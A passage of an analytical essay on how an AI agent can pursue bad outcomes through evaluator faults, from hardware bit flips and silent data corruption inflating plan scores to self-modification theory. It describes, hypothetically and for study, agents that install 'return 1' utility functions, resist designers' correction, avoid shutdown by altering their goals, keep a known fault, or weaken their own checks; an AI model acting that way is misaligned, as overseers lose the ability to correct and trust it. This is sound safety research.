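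The same argument applies to the stuck bit. Let S* be the rule "saleable weight, plus 64 for heavy watering". The physical facts about the greenhouse computer are the same whether we consider it an implementation of S or of S*. If we consider it an implementation of S, it has an evaluator fault. If we consider it an implementation of S*, it works perfectly, and a technician who replaces the memory cell breaks it.

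This weakens the hardware view if its appeal was that it left out people's intentions. H depends on an interpretation of the voltages and on a decision about which events count as the machine computing a score and which count as interference. The argument favours the designers' view for machines that somebody designed, because the designers' intentions select S over S*. It also implies that a machine that fell from the sky has no definite function, so the third answer applies to intact machines as well as damaged ones.

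One reply to Kripke is to define normal operation in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and supply voltages, and to count the machine as computing whatever it would output within that range. This handles a chip that fails from overheating, but not a bit that is stuck under normal conditions, where the reply yields H with the fault included. It also gives little help with inputs too large for any physical device. Edward Stabler argued in 1987 that a small and natural addition to the standard account of computing is enough to avoid Kripke's circularity.

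Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher of computing, accepts that malfunction involves purposes but thinks science can study them. On his account, the function of a part is the stable contribution it makes to the goals of organisms. A heart's function is to pump blood because this helps the animal survive, and an artefact's function is to do what serves its users. If this account works, malfunction in a living thing needs no designer. But even on his account, the standard for a greenhouse computer still comes from people.

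Buechner (2018) takes the opposite side in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* and extends the argument from minds to physical computers. He thinks it threatens the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. He also asks, but does not answer, which user gets to stipulate what a computer is computing. This matters in practice when an agent has several designers, an owner and many users, who may have different specifications in mind.

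Kripke's argument is less of an obstacle to assigning blame than it first appears. Once people agree on S and on how to read the machine's outputs, an engineer can test whether H gives 20 or 84 for a particular harvest. "Evaluator fault" then has a definite meaning relative to S. The hardware view is still better for predicting what the agent will do next, but calling anything a fault makes sense only on the designers' view. People who hold these two views about the same greenhouse may agree on every fact about it.

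Self-modification makes it harder to say whose intentions count. Suppose the greenhouse computer writes its own successor and carefully copies H, including the 64 extra points for heavy watering, into the new program, which runs on a flawless chip. The successor still has an evaluator fault by the standard of the original designers' S, now in the code, even though it is a perfect copy of what its immediate maker was built to preserve.

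## Scores produced by hardware faults

The stuck bit in the greenhouse computer affects every score that passes through one memory cell, so a technician who tested a few harvests would probably notice it. A subtler evaluator fault might appear only while the machine is scoring one particular plan. H would match S on every other plan, so ordinary tests would miss the fault, but a search that scores billions of plans could still run into it.

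This possibility is the basis of an argument that an agent with the right utility function and correct code could still pursue a world its designers would reject. The argument has five steps:

1. The designers have specified the right utility function, and the code that implements it contains no mistakes.
2. Memory is a physical device, and some patterns of access to it can change bits that the program never wrote to.
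3. To score a possible world, the evaluator has to process a description of it, and different descriptions make the machine use its memory differently. Some description might therefore disturb the evaluator while it is being scored, and the result might be an enormous number.
4. A strong search returns whichever plan scores highest.
5. The agent therefore carries out the plan that leads to that world, although the specification ranks it low.

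The agent scores a description, as it does for every other plan, and gets a wrong number. It doesn't rewrite its utility function or tamper with its machine. The disturbed bit may hold an intermediate result that the next calculation overwrites, so an engineer who inspected the machine afterwards might find nothing wrong.

A very simple planner is enough to show how this works:

```
best = first plan
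for each remaining plan:
    if utility(world(plan)) > utility(world(best)):
        best = plan
carry out best
```

The example assumes that `world` perfectly predicts what a plan would lead to, so only the evaluator can go wrong. Suppose correct scores lie between 0 and 1. The first plan scores 0.6. The next scores 0.8 and replaces it. Another plan leads to a worthless world that S scores at 0, but processing that world's description flips some bits, and `utility` returns 999,999,999. That plan replaces the one that scored 0.8, no later plan can beat it, and the agent carries it out. The program never compares the score with S, because it can access S only through `utility`.

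### Would a search find the fault?

One objection is that nothing steers the search towards the fault. An ordinary search receives only scores, not information about the memory chips, so it can't identify which descriptions would disturb them. People who exploit hardware weaknesses study the hardware and work hard to create the conditions that cause faults. A search would do the same only if somebody gave it the hardware design and an evaluator that rewarded finding faults.

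This reply works well against the claim that a clever agent will home in on its own hardware faults. But the argument only requires the search to keep a faulty score once it finds one, and the loop above does that without any information about hardware. The chance of a wrong optimum then depends on how many descriptions trigger a fault and how many the search examines. A search that improves plans by small changes could still be steered towards a fault if a partial disturbance raised the score a little, because it could follow the rising scores. It could not find a bit flip this way if the flip affected one description and left the scores of its neighbours unchanged.

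Another objection is that the designers made a mistake by passing H to the search, since they wanted it to maximise S. That may be true, but standard planning software takes as its input a function the computer can run, and any such function is physically implemented. The agent could try to choose a safer function, but it would have to score the candidates with the evaluator it already has.

A further objection is that the faulty score may not recur, since H can depend on the machine's state as well as on the plan. The loop above rescores the current best plan at every comparison, so if a plan ranked first because of a one-off fault, the next decent plan would replace it. Many real programs instead store the best score to halve the number of evaluations, and they would keep the false score until the end. The objection is therefore strong for one-off faults in a search that rescores its best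 plan. It does not apply to a fault that recurs whenever the machine processes the same description.

### The arithmetic of a large search

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all plan descriptions trigger a fault that raises the score above that of every sound plan. If a search draws $n$ descriptions independently, the probability that it meets at least one of them is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a billion, a search over a million plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering a trigger. The chance is about 63% for a billion plans and above 99.99% for ten billion. A fault too rare for any test to find will therefore almost certainly decide the outcome of a large enough search.

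This result depends on three assumptions. One is that the draws are independent. Real searches often examine many small variations on a few plans, and if none of these variations uses memory in a way that triggers the fault, another billion may not either. In other cases, the plans that trigger the fault may be similar to one another, so a search that finds one soon finds many.

The fault must also be repeatable, at least if the search scores its best plans more than once. Suppose faults occur at random, once in a billion evaluations, regardless of the plan's description. The chance that two evaluations of the same plan both go wrong is one in a billion billion, so a search that scored ten billion plans twice each would have about a one in 100 million chance of a double fault. But if the description itself causes the fault, evaluating the plan again on the same machine gives no protection.

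Finally, the fault must raise the score enough to win. If one description in a billion triggered a fault, but only one fault in 200 produced a winning score, the probability of such a score among ten billion plans would fall to about 5%.

Small errors also do little harm when they do win. If H never differs from S by more than ε, then

$$S(\text{chosen}) \ge H(\text{chosen})-\varepsilon \ge H(\text{best})-\varepsilon \ge S(\text{best})-2\varepsilon,$$

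where "best" is the plan among those searched that S ranks highest. When every score is accurate to within 0.01, the chosen plan is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. The argument therefore needs large upward errors, and it matters how often real machines make them.

### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

Access patterns are known to disturb memory. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that repeatedly reading one address can corrupt data at other addresses, an effect now called rowhammer. They studied DRAM, the main memory of most computers, whose cells become harder to isolate electrically as they shrink. *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of the work, reports that 110 of the 129 memory modules tested were vulnerable, including all those made in 2012 and 2013.

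Graphics processors, which run most large AI systems, have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first successful rowhammer attack on a graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped eight bits across four banks of its memory after attacking each bank for 30 hours. They flipped none on two other NVIDIA models, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

In *GPUThor*, Lin and Qu (2026) caused between 500 and 23,500 times more bit flips than earlier attacks on graphics processors, across four NVIDIA models. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 processors with the same type of memory, GDDR6, and found most of them vulnerable. They failed to compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory.

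All of these flips came from programs written to cause them. An evaluator scoring a plan would have to produce a similar pattern of accesses by accident. The rowhammer results show that the hardware fault described in the argument is physically possible, but they don't establish how likely such an accident is.

### Chips that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without any error message, is better evidence that particular inputs can trigger faults, and it can happen without an attacker. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook. The software computed each file's size before decompressing it, and one machine sometimes got zero for a file that was not empty, so the software skipped that file.

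The engineers traced the problem to a single processor core. It always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². The fault had looked random while the machine was running several tasks at once, but it became consistent for certain inputs once the engineers ran a single task. It therefore meets the condition that a fault must be repeatable. The same chip also returned some values that were too high, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷, and 1 instead of 0 for another calculation.

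If that core had been scoring plans, a search would have treated the plan with the inflated score as an improvement. A 22% error would only let a plan beat close competitors, though, and Dixit and colleagues describe nothing like a jump from 0 to 999,999,999.

Such chips are more common than many engineers expected. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Google's data centres to estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. Meta (2025) also reports silent data corruption in about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about, such as those caused by cosmic rays.

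A search on one randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.1% chance of using a bad one. A search spread over 10,000 chips will almost certainly include at least one bad chip, and should include about ten. The known bad processors that Mitra and colleagues tested gave wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days per chip. Ten such chips would produce a wrong output roughly every five days. Faults cluster on particular machines, so the number of machines in a search matters as well as the number of plans.

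The one-in-a-billion figure in the probability example is invented, but some measured error rates are of a similar size. *DROIDCCT* (2026), a very large test of cryptography on Android devices, found roughly one invalid RSA digital signature per 10 billion signing operations after excluding software bugs. Checking a valid signature failed about once in 25 million attempts. A 2007 study at CERN, which *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) recounts, found permanent corruption in about 1.2 billionths of the data written. These rates are averages over many machines and operations, and they include downward errors, so we can't infer from them what fraction of plan descriptions would trigger a fault on a given machine.

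### Crashes, zeros and software bugs

Some critics of the argument expect most hardware faults to crash the program or break something unimportant. This would make the argument much weaker, because a crashed program carries out no plan. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre graphics processor in detail. They forced single points in its logic to stay at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs. They recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and about 28,000 in which the machine reported an error or hung. These totals exclude faults that didn't change the output. So a fault that had some effect was nearly as likely to be silent as to be noticed, at least for permanent faults of this kind.

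The wrong values give the argument less support. About 51% were zeros, and only 0.49% were positive infinity, the value most certain to win a search for the highest score. Most of the rest were valid numbers with some bits flipped, and flips were less common in the bits that most affect a number's size. Large upward errors therefore seem to be a small minority of silent errors. However, which errors are most dangerous depends on how the score is defined. A false zero, the most common wrong value, would make a plan look perfect to a planner that minimises cost or one whose utilities are all negative.

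Software mistakes cause more failures than hardware faults do. *DROIDCCT* suggests that less common software bugs may be responsible for hundreds of thousands of invalid signatures of another type, which it had yet to explain. Even when engineers have reason to suspect the hardware, they are usually wrong. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company repeated about 0.25% of the steps in a large training run because it suspected silent corruption. Only 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, which amounts to about one in every 6,700 training steps.

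Ordinary programs do not search billions of inputs for the largest output, so their record understates the risk of hardware faults in a powerful search. It also understates the risk of software bugs, because a search will keep a plan that scores well through a coding mistake. The argument about hardware faults excludes such bugs by assuming that the code is correct, but in a real agent they would probably cause a wrong optimum long before a hardware fault did.

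### Hardening and redundancy

The easiest protection is to check whether a score is possible. If S only takes values between 0 and 1, the program can reject 999,999,999 immediately, but it can't catch a faulty score of 1, which would also win. Tung and colleagues make a similar point about checking for infinities and results that are not numbers, which made up only about 1% of the wrong values in their simulation.

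Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can detect and repair small changes. NVIDIA recommends it as a defense against rowhammer, but it doesn't remove the physical weakness, according to ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps*. Lin and Qu caused two or three bit flips at once, more than the memory could correct. Dixit and colleagues note that many parts of a processor don't have this protection. If a chip multiplies incorrectly and stores the wrong product intact, the memory's checks won't detect the error.

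Programmers can also make copies of the program arrange their data differently. A description that disturbs one copy through a particular pattern of accesses would then probably not disturb another.

Redundancy means doing the calculation more than once. Two runs can reveal an error and three can correct it by majority vote, but they take two or three times the computation. The runs help only if they don't fail in the same way, so repeating a calculation on the same core is risky. The core at Facebook would have given the same wrong answer for 1.1⁵³ every time. Google engineer Peter Hochschild, quoted by Slashdot, described a faulty core that encrypted data incorrectly, so that no other core could decrypt the result. Encrypting and decrypting a test message on that core would not have revealed the fault.

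Training systems already use a form of redundancy that needs less computation because it repeats only suspicious steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes recomputing a step when its effect on the model looks harmful. Recomputing should give the same result on a healthy machine and will most likely change a corrupted one, though a repeatable fault could pass this test. Google also compares checksums (short summaries of intermediate results) between devices and says this identifies a faulty chip within minutes.

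A planner could do something similar without doubling its computation. Only the winning plan needs a second score, so a search over ten billion plans could check its winner with one more evaluation on a different chip. If the scores disagree, it can reject the plan and check the runner-up. A search that builds new plans from its best earlier ones should check those earlier plans too, because a single false score could otherwise fill later rounds with variations on a bad plan. This protects very well against a defect in one chip, but much less well against a design error that every chip of the same model shares.

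Programs can also check a large calculation with checksums built into the mathematics, which *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes as a lower-overhead supplement to hardware protection. But the checker can fail too. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents a method that locates an error in a matrix calculation, and acknowledges that a fault in the verifier can mislead this method, as it can any other checksum scheme. If a planner compares scores from two chips, the comparison becomes part of the evaluator, and a large enough search may find a plan that gets past it. Each added check lowers the probability in the formula but does not make it zero.

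### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification could in principle prove that the evaluator's code computes S for every description, which would deal with the software bugs. But the proof, like the Gödel machine's proofs, would hold only for a computer that satisfies its axioms. If one axiom is that memory changes only when the program writes to it, the proof rules out descriptions that flip bits when they are read, even though such descriptions are possible on the actual chip.

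Engineers have relied on such assumptions for decades. Govindaraju (2021) writes in *Cores that don't count* that most system software treats processors as *fail-stop*, meaning they either work correctly or stop. Mitra and colleagues say this assumption no longer holds, and neither does the common belief that a chip that works when new will keep working throughout its life.

A proof can start from a weaker assumption. For example, it might show that an evaluator with three chips returns the correct score whenever at most one of them is wrong and the voting circuit works. This guarantee is useful because it covers every description, including those nobody thought to test. It does not establish whether two chips will ever be wrong about the same plan. Engineers can investigate that only by testing the chips, and such tests often fail to find the fault. When Google sent suspect chips back to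 their manufacturers for analysis, the manufacturers could not reproduce any incorrect behaviour in 36% of them.

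## Keeping, repairing or replacing one's own utility function

A greenhouse computer that writes its own successor could copy its evaluator, repair it, or install a different one. In the best-known argument on the subject, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted in 2008 that such an agent would keep the goal it already has. A future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve that goal than one with a different goal, so an agent that can foresee this will avoid changing its goal.

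*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the argument with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the paperclip goal will almost certainly win.

In this argument, goal preservation is a means to an end, so an agent may have reason to change its goal when doing so would serve the current goal better. Omohundro listed three such exceptions: an agent may have preferences about the form of its own utility function, need the resources used to store it, or benefit from showing other agents a different one. The argument also depends on the agent being able to predict what a modification will do and judging the result by its present utility function, neither of which is guaranteed.

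### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument by giving every action two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world. The other selects the policy, or in a second version of their model the utility function, that will control the agent at the next step. If the agent selects its current policy or utility function again, it stays the same. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a program that adjusts its choices as rewards come in still follows one fixed rule that maps histories to actions.

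Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives the state of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type `setAgentUtility("return 1")`, which replaces its utility function with one that gives every history the highest possible score. Whether it does so depends on its *value function*, the formula by which it scores actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three:

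$$Q^{\text{he}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u_{t+1}(hae)+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(hae)\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig}}_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u_t(hae)+\gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(hae)\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u_t(hae)+\gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}_t(hae)\big]$$

$u_t$ is the present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ is the one the action installs. $\pi$ is the present policy and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the one in control after the action. A *hedonistic* agent (he) judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent (ig) judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent (re) also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its future actions.

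Suppose the chess agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, and γ is 0.9. If it installs the new function, every move will look equally good to it, and suppose its average reward then falls to 0.1 from the next step on. The three formulas give these values:

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of installing "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Installs it |
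| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its function |

The realistic agent's 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the current move and 0.9 for all the poor play that follows.

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues proves that, for a hedonistic agent, always installing the utility function that returns 1 is optimal in every environment, because it yields 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can achieve. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its future policy. After the change, the agent may care only about surviving to keep receiving high scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down.

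Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in one self-modification. It may damage its own circuits, because it does not expect the damage to affect what it does next. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed with a dualistic picture of the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

In both cases the original utility function was fine, by assumption. The fault was in how the agent valued actions, which is a pursuit failure. If the hedonistic agent then installs "return 1", an engineer who examines it will find an evaluator that doesn't match the specification, and could easily mistake this result of the pursuit failure for its cause.

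### What the realistic agent's theorem proves

If an agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function, any policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen (Theorem 16).

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would act worse than the original after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so the successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original. The agent could keep the original, so it rejects the successor. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

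The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that will never arise. In 2012, Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, showed that some optimal policy does not modify itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents, and his result did not cover ties. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

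The most important assumption is *modification independence*. If two histories contain the same world actions and the same percepts, every available utility function must give them the same score, and the agent must make the same predictions from both, regardless of how it modified itself. With this assumption, the designers do not have to penalize self-modification in the utility function. Such a penalty could also discourage useful changes, such as making the program faster.

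Everitt and colleagues call the assumption that self-modification does not affect what the agent observes next mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. For an embedded agent, this is quite a strong assumption. Rewriting a program takes time and electricity, a bad edit can crash the machine, and people may read the new code and respond to it. In each case, the modification affects the agent's later observations.

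The model also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, knows exactly what each one does, and always makes the best choice, and that nobody else can modify it. The theorem guarantees good results by the original utility function, but that function may itself be bad. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues also expect such an agent to remove any rule that makes it explore when exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the program that sends the agent its rewards, since this leaves the utility function unchanged.

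### Small errors that grow

Real agents do not always make the best choice, and this matters more than several other imperfections. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model of Everitt and colleagues but allows four kinds of error. An agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too steeply.

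Only poor choices compound through self-modification. Suppose the agent's initial policy comes within ε of the best possible value. A loss of δ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ from the point of view of the first step, so the initial policy can include a self-modification that leads to a large loss far enough in the future. The worst expected loss at step $t$ is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

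With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, all that the agent could have gained from then on. An agent that cannot modify itself, and whose policy is within ε of the best in every situation, loses at most ε of its future value at any step.

The loss from each of the other three errors has a limit that doesn't grow with time. If the utility of every step is wrong by at most ε, an otherwise perfect agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. If its probabilities are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most about 1.65. These agents still choose the best actions according to their almost correct knowledge, so the ability to modify themselves doesn't worsen their worst case.

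This result covers only small flaws, so it doesn't show that a flaw in the utility function is in general less dangerous than a flaw in the agent's choices. If a hardware fault gives a worthless outcome a score of 1 instead of 0, ε is 1. The formula then guarantees nothing, because it gives a limit of 20, twice the most the agent could lose.

Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case and do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. Their result is less worrying if the designers really care about the future as little as the discount factor implies, because the loss measured from the first step is still at most ε. It is a serious problem if the designers discounted the future only to make planning easier. Knowing how unreliable its choices are might help the agent, but Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same error.

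### Edits that damage later learning

A self-modifying agent can also harm itself by judging each edit only by its immediate benefit. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that make an edit whenever they can prove that it immediately raises utility, given their evidence. A Gödel machine's proof must instead cover the rest of the machine's life, including any harm to later learning that the machine's axioms describe.

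One of their examples is an agent that learns to label points on a line as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. The agent may raise the polynomial's degree, which never worsens its best fit to the examples it has seen. But a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different points, even random ones. If the agent has seen only ten examples, it can reach that degree through a series of increases, each of which seems helpful or at least harmless, and its perfect fit will then be no evidence that it will label new points correctly.

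The standard measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ on a line, it is $d+1$. Wang and colleagues call a family *learnable* if enough examples make it very likely that the learner comes close to the best rule in the family, whatever process generates the examples. They prove that a self-modifying agent preserves learnability if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together. A finite VC dimension for each version of the agent isn't enough, because the degree could keep rising forever.

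The result that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn needs stronger assumptions. The agent's utility must directly reward flexibility, and an edit that increases flexibility without worsening the fit must always be available. Few designers would reward flexibility for its own sake, but the boundary doesn't depend on such a reward. An agent free to raise its flexibility may cross the boundary for other reasons.

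Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if the new version does better than the old one by a fixed margin on separate data and stays within a family of rules whose flexibility the designers capped before looking at those data. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error rate by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten edits.

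This guarantee requires the examples to come independently from a source that doesn't change, a condition that may not hold when an agent acts on its surroundings. It also requires the tests to stay in place. An agent that can edit its own rule for accepting edits may have a reason to weaken it, and a second rule that protected the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved this problem.

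### Changing a goal to make a promise believable

Modification independence fails most clearly when other agents can see the utility function. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers become afraid of it and consider switching it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires.

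A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can be right to replace its utility function, even as judged by that function. Suppose that if it keeps the function, it has a 10% chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, so its expected output is 100,000. If it changes the function, it has a 90% chance of surviving to make 500,000, so its expected output is 450,000.

Miller and colleagues argue that the machine could not reassure the programmers by keeping its old function and behaving as the new one would require, because the programmers respond to the function itself. The argument therefore requires that the utility function be at least partly observable and that the machine care how others treat it. An agent much stronger than everyone around it has no such reason to change its function, nor does an agent that can safely fake the change. In the story, the machine considers faking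 it but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch the deception.

The machine follows the principle behind Theorem 16, because it judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how it will behave. The theorem itself doesn't apply, because the machine's observations now depend on its modifications. An engineer who later compared the evaluator with the original specification would find that they disagree, which is by definition an evaluator fault. Yet the machine changed its evaluator because this was the best way to satisfy the specification, and no part of it had malfunctioned.

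### Repairing a faulty evaluator

An agent with a hardware fault faces a different choice. Its evaluator H already differs from the specification S, so keeping H no longer means keeping S.

Suppose correct scores range from 0 to 10, and the fault affects only the description of a worthless world, W. S scores W at 0, but H returns 1,000 when the machine processes the full description of W. The agent can leave its evaluator alone (future X) or repair it (future Y).

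The agent hasn't found W yet, but its world model includes the possibility of memory chip failures. It estimates that if it leaves the evaluator alone, there is a 70% chance that it will carry out an ordinary plan worth 8 and a 30% chance that a fault will lead it to a world worth 0. X is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0, or 5.6. A repair would remove the danger but lower the value by 0.5, so Y is worth 8 − 0.5, or 7.5.

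| Candidate | Score by S | Score by H |
|---|---|---|
| X: leave the evaluator alone | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Y: repair the evaluator | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| W: the worthless world, fully described | 0 | 1,000 |

The calculation for X includes a worthless world. The agent has only a rough description of that world, something like "a hardware fault leads to a world of no value", and this description doesn't trigger the fault, so H scores the world correctly. H and S therefore agree about both X and Y, and H ranks the repair higher even though it is faulty.

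The agent cannot take the score of 1,000 into account before it has evaluated W, so it cannot refuse the repair to protect its chance of getting that score. Until then, its reasons for making the repair are the same as they would be if its evaluator were sound.

Once the search has evaluated W, the planner compares three candidates. H still ranks Y above X, but it ranks W above both. The goal-preservation argument is now a reason against repairing the evaluator. A successor with a sound evaluator would give W a 0 and do something else, so the repair would lose more than 990 points by H's scores. Unless something else in the program intervenes, the agent leaves the fault in place and carries out W.

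By this stage the agent has two different scores for what may be the same future. The rough description, "Leave the evaluator alone and let a fault lead to a worthless world", scores 0 because its outcome is worthless, while the full description of that outcome scores 1,000. A program that compared scores for rough and detailed descriptions could treat such a disagreement as a sign of a fault, but a simple planner takes the larger number.

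The agent is willing to change its evaluator before it finds W. Whether this is an exception to goal preservation depends on what counts as the goal. If the goal is S, the repair preserves it. If the goal is H, the repair changes it, but H scores the change higher than no change, as the paperclip function did in the story about the promise.

A perfectly rational agent never has this window for repair, so Theorem 16 doesn't describe it. The agent's first policy is already the best of all possible policies according to its utility function. If that function is H and the agent can bring about W, that policy is to pursue W from the start. Only an agent that needs time to search can suspect a fault before it finds a description that triggers the fault.

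### Which comes first

The outcome therefore depends on how many plans the agent scores before it completes the repair. Suppose one plan description in a billion triggers a winning fault, and the agent draws descriptions independently. If it scores a million plans a day and takes 30 days to recognise the danger and repair its evaluator, it has about a 3% chance of finding a trigger first. A more capable agent that completes the repair in three days but searches 100 times as fast scores 300 million plans before then, and its chance of finding a trigger is about 26%.

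Greater intelligence can therefore help or hurt, because it shortens the time needed for the repair but also increases the number of plans the agent examines in that time. A human engineer would think of the general possibility of hardware failure long before thinking of any particular input that causes it. An AI system might be very fast at finding inputs that make a function return a large number and much slower at deciding that its own hardware needs maintenance.

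An ordinary search procedure has no safeguards to encourage the agent to repair its evaluator before a large search, but designers can add some. They can test the evaluator before allowing one, or limit the search until the agent has had time to examine its own machinery. They could also make the planner stop at intervals and score the option of continuing. H would probably score a rough description of that option correctly, so if continuing were dangerous enough, repairing the evaluator first would score higher.

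### Knowing about a fault

Loosemore would regard an agent that carried out W as unintelligent. He argues that a capable system would know its reasoning can fail, and he calls it the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" to assume that such a system would still act on its conclusions without reconsidering them. He expects the system to notice that this assumption contradicts what it knows about itself, and to rewrite itself to give a secure place to the code that checks its goals against the programmers' intentions.

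His prediction is plausible for errors in an agent's beliefs. If the greenhouse computer wrongly predicts that heavy watering will produce 45 saleable kilos, it has good reason to correct the prediction, because the error lowers its expected utility by its own current standard. Before it finds W, the agent has the same reason to correct a suspected fault in the evaluator.

Knowing about an error does not by itself give an agent a motive to correct it. An agent chooses a repair only if the repair scores higher than the alternatives. The greenhouse computer that maximises total weight has no reason to change its formula, even if its designers clearly object to the results. An agent that has found W also has no reason to repair its hardware fault. Even if it can explain exactly which memory cell failed, "repair the cell" still scores 7.5 against 1,000.

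In 2006, Hibbard made an objection similar to Loosemore's, in reply to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He asked how a machine could be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The machine might easily tell them apart, but its behavior depends on whether its evaluator gives them different scores.

Designers can give the agent a motive by making it treat H as a measuring instrument. The agent would then try to maximise S and use H's output as evidence about S. If it knew that S never exceeds 10, it would infer from a reading of 1,000 that H had failed, and W would have a low expected utility. Loosemore's prediction would be reasonable for this design. However, the agent's evaluator would then be its calculation of the expected value of S, and a fault in that calculation would bring back the same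 problem.

### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Some designs give an agent a reason to interfere with a utility function that works as intended. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes an agent whose definition includes learning what people value and updating its utility function as its knowledge improves and people's values change. But if the agent plans by its present estimate of human values, it will prefer futures in which it keeps acting on that estimate, so it may remove the updating step. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the utility function and the definition of the agent. Everitt and colleagues likewise expect a realistic agent of this kind to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

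Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of how it computes values, including the updates. It does this in four steps:

1. For each of its past actions, it calculates how good the later results were, using human values as they stood just before the action.
2. It records these results as a history of actions and values. Later entries use more recent human values, so the history also reflects the updates.
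3. It looks for a model that explains the history and uses it to predict the value of each possible next action.
4. It chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

The agent never plans far ahead with a frozen utility function. The model has learned from successive evaluations made while the function kept changing, so it should predict the value that the updating procedure will produce. Removing that procedure therefore has no built-in advantage.

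Using people's changing values creates another danger, because the agent could get higher scores by making people easier to please. Hibbard therefore scores the results of each action twice, once by people's values before the action and once by their values afterwards. Suppose the same results score 0.6 by the earlier values and 0.9 by the later ones. The increase of 0.3 comes entirely from the change in people's values, so under the strictest version of his rule, the agent records a value of 0 for that action. He also considers weaker versions based on the average increase or the trend over time.

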